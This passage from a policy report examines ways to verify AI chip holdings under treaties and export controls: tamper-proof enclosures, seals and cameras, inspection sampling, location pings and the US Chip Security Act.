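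That may be more than owners would accept. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that extra costs become a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require the system, and 20% if it has high-level support. They add that spares work better in the NVL72, whose accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and a dead chip disrupts the traffic.

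Retrofitting existing accelerators with flexHEG is faster than waiting for new chips to replace them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. In a retrofit, the guarantee processor could go into a spare slot in the server or replace the network card, which already handles the data that accelerators exchange with other servers.

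In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected a retrofitted version to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But the verifier first has to find the existing chips, and an owner might not declare some of them. A retrofitted processor is also easier to separate from its accelerator than one built into the same chip.

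### Opening the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways an enclosure could disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and engineers could add them to existing hardware. Thousands of tiny one-time switches inside the chip would disable it more thoroughly, but the manufacturer would have to design them in.

This destruction may still be necessary even if the enclosure acts as a PUF. Without the PUF's key, the accelerator cannot decrypt something it needs to run, such as its firmware, but many accelerators can run the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an adversary who obtained one working copy of the firmware could unlock all of their devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypting the chip's calibration values instead would fail in a similar way if the adversary learned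 how to recalibrate the chip.

However, the leak would not restore the destroyed key. If the accelerator also signed its attestations with that key, it could work again but could not prove its identity. A PUF enclosure is therefore better at revealing that an accelerator has left the verifier's supervision than at preventing its later use. Rebuilding the key is also too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors, which can respond in about a millisecond.

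### The cost of each defeat

According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest FIPS 140 security rating in 2025. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still judge that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures. They find it difficult to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device.

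The unknown cost of defeating each enclosure largely determines whether the enclosures would be useful in a treaty. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. At $10,000 per enclosure, defeating 10,000 of them would cost $100 million, which such a state could easily afford. At $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, and the state might look for another way to cheat. A demonstration that someone can open one enclosure does not establish the cost per enclosure, or how many others the attacker ruined first.

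O'Gara and colleagues suggest two ways to keep that cost high. Manufacturers could vary the design, so that a method developed for one accelerator does not work on all of them. Owners also replace accelerators after about three years, which limits how long an attacker can profit from a weakness if the next generation fixes it.

### Identifiers, seals and cameras in a treaty

Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how feasible various measures are and how long they would take to develop, counting from November 2024.

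| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of who owns each chip and where it is | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors identify and count chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances and perimeters | High | Under 2 years |
| Secure identity for each chip | High | 1–3 years |
| Ping-based location checks | High | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
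| Chips that tampering disables | Medium | 1–5 years |

Inspectors can count chips almost immediately, but they need reliable identifiers to know which chips they are counting, and those take longer to put in place. Scher and Thiergart say that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust" and suggest a private key or PUF in each chip. Until chips have identifiers that can withstand tampering by their holder, inspectors could count dummies, or count the same accelerator twice.

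Tamper-evident measures for AI accelerators include seals, special packaging and video surveillance. Many data centres already have cameras, but under a treaty the inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips, to check that nobody removes, adds or alters any. A camera cannot show what happens inside a closed server. The camera also has to be in the right hall, because genuine footage of another hall would be a form of relay attack.

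Petrie and Aarne think seals and cameras would be fairly simple to adapt from nuclear monitoring. They accept that people can defeat some older seals, but expect that defeating those on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide. But the Los Alamos tests suggest the labour would not be much of an obstacle. The cameras would therefore have to provide much of the protection, so the holder must not control them.

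The reports disagree about how far inspections can replace better hardware. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as visits to data centres, can often make up for missing technology, and that the obstacle is mainly political. O'Gara and colleagues think inspections can only be so thorough, and prefer hardware that prevents tampering so that the verifier need not trust everyone who can touch it.

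In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose relying on several largely independent sources of evidence, including security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect a state to be able to circumvent the technical measures until there is much more research, and they list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

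### How many servers to check

A verifier does not have to examine every server. Suppose that a data centre should contain 10,000 servers and the holder has replaced 100 of them. The chance that a random sample of *n* servers contains none of the replacements is

(9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × (9,898 / 9,998) × …,

with *n* factors in all. For 294 servers, this comes to just under 5%. If inspectors recognise every replacement they examine, checking 294 servers therefore gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one.

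Inspectors may not recognise every replacement. The next table shows how much larger the sample must then be, assuming they have the same independent chance of recognising each one.

| Chance of noticing a replacement when examining it | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 294 |
| 50% | About 590 |
| 10% | About 2,950 |
| 3% | About 9,840 |
| 1% | Impossible: checking all 10,000 gives 63% |
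| 0% | Impossible |

Below about 3%, no sample is large enough. A verifier choosing between a better check and a larger sample should usually improve the check first, because that also makes every later inspection more effective.

If the holder has replaced only ten servers, inspectors need to check about 2,590 to have a 95% chance of including at least one replacement, even if they recognise every replacement they check. But a treaty may not need to catch such small violations. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of accelerators for several months. With eight accelerators per server, 2,000 accelerators would come from 250 servers, and a sample of 118 would give inspectors the same 95% chance.

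An inspector can detect a non-working dummy replacement by requesting a signature, but a working replacement server of the same model can produce a genuine signature. To detect the working replacement, the inspector has to compare its key, or a tag bonded to the hardware, with the enrolment record.

The calculation also requires a random sample. The verifier should choose rack positions once the holder can no longer move anything. If the verifier instead reads out serial numbers and lets staff fetch the servers, the staff could bring the same machine several times with a new label each time.

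### Inspections compared with pings

Export controls cover chips spread over many countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but recommends reserving them for high-risk exports because they are expensive. Video tours are cheaper but easier to stage. Ping-based checks do not need a visit, but they reveal little while the chip is in a box or a warehouse.

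In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a comparison of ways to track AI chips by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, sending chips in by post, inventory software and satellite positioning were not secure enough.

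CSET then simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. Feldgoise still said pings have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

The ranking depends on the chips themselves answering the pings, and it could reverse if holders used extracted keys to set up decoys. Suppose 100 chips have gone missing, pinging the whole fleet costs $100,000 and inspecting it costs $1 million. If each method finds 90 of the missing chips, pings cost about $1,100 per chip found and inspections about $11,100. If the holder has working decoys for 95 of the 100, pings find at most five, at least $20,000 each. Inspections would then be cheaper per chip found, but only if inspectors could recognise the decoys, so they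 need a reliable identifier too.

CSET's result is therefore most useful against smugglers who cannot extract keys. It does not show that pings could replace inspections under a treaty between states with advanced laboratories.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill on location verification for exported AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

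*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or "a physical security mechanism". One example is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

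This wording seems broad enough to include tags and seals, but it does not require them. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads audits as one of about four options the Commerce Department can choose from. Rehman also objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, so a holder might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

A company can also pass an inventory audit with non-working replicas while the real chips are elsewhere, as BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes and the Supermicro case illustrates. Commerce Department rules could address both problems by requiring unannounced visits and having auditors check each sampled server against an enrolled key or tag.

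Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to that bill. By November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate version, according to *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article.

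Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. Committee members wanted those measures in the defence bill. Congress was still considering stricter chip controls then, and the Act had not become law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told *MIT Technology Review* that when technical safeguards came up, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

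Both statements could be true, because getting an honest owner's chips to report their location is much easier than making the report reliable when the owner wants to deceive the verifier. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to use location checks on cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips, but Nvidia has given no start date. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish most countries but not two data centres in the same city, so a location check could not replace a tag or seal for showing which building a server is in.

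Even an accurate location may not reveal whom a chip is serving. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale.

### Secrecy, sabotage and downtime

Even owners who intend to follow every rule have reasons to object to these devices, because a guarantee processor that can read an accelerator's memory could expose a company's AI model or a government's military work. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for agencies to listen to calls. Worries about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use.

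The Center for AI Safety, which defends the Chip Security Act, replies that location software would not reveal what a chip was computing, and that companies such as Nvidia already collect more intrusive data about their customers. This is a reasonable answer for location pings, but not for a device with access to the accelerator's memory. For such devices, Petrie and Aarne propose checking the rules inside the enclosure, so that only a signed result leaves it. They would publish the guarantee processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips, which would let owners look for hidden functions.

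Sabotage is harder to rule out, because an adversary could trigger enclosures that can destroy accelerators, perhaps in thousands of machines at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest having guarantee processors from several manufacturers vote, but they warn that each extra supplier may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the system. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would help against a malicious command but not against somebody who set off the sensors directly.

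Even without an attacker, false alarms could regularly disrupt training. If each of 10,000 enclosures had one false alarm per century on average, the owner would lose about 100 servers a year, or two a week, and each loss could interrupt a training run that used many other machines. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using two layers of batteries to allow some maintenance. Removing the outer battery would trigger a response only after a delay, giving staff time to work on equipment outside the protected area.

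If a tamper-evident enclosure gives a false alarm, the owner needs only an inspector's visit rather than a new server. The drawback for the verifier is that an owner who openly breaks the agreement can keep using the hardware.
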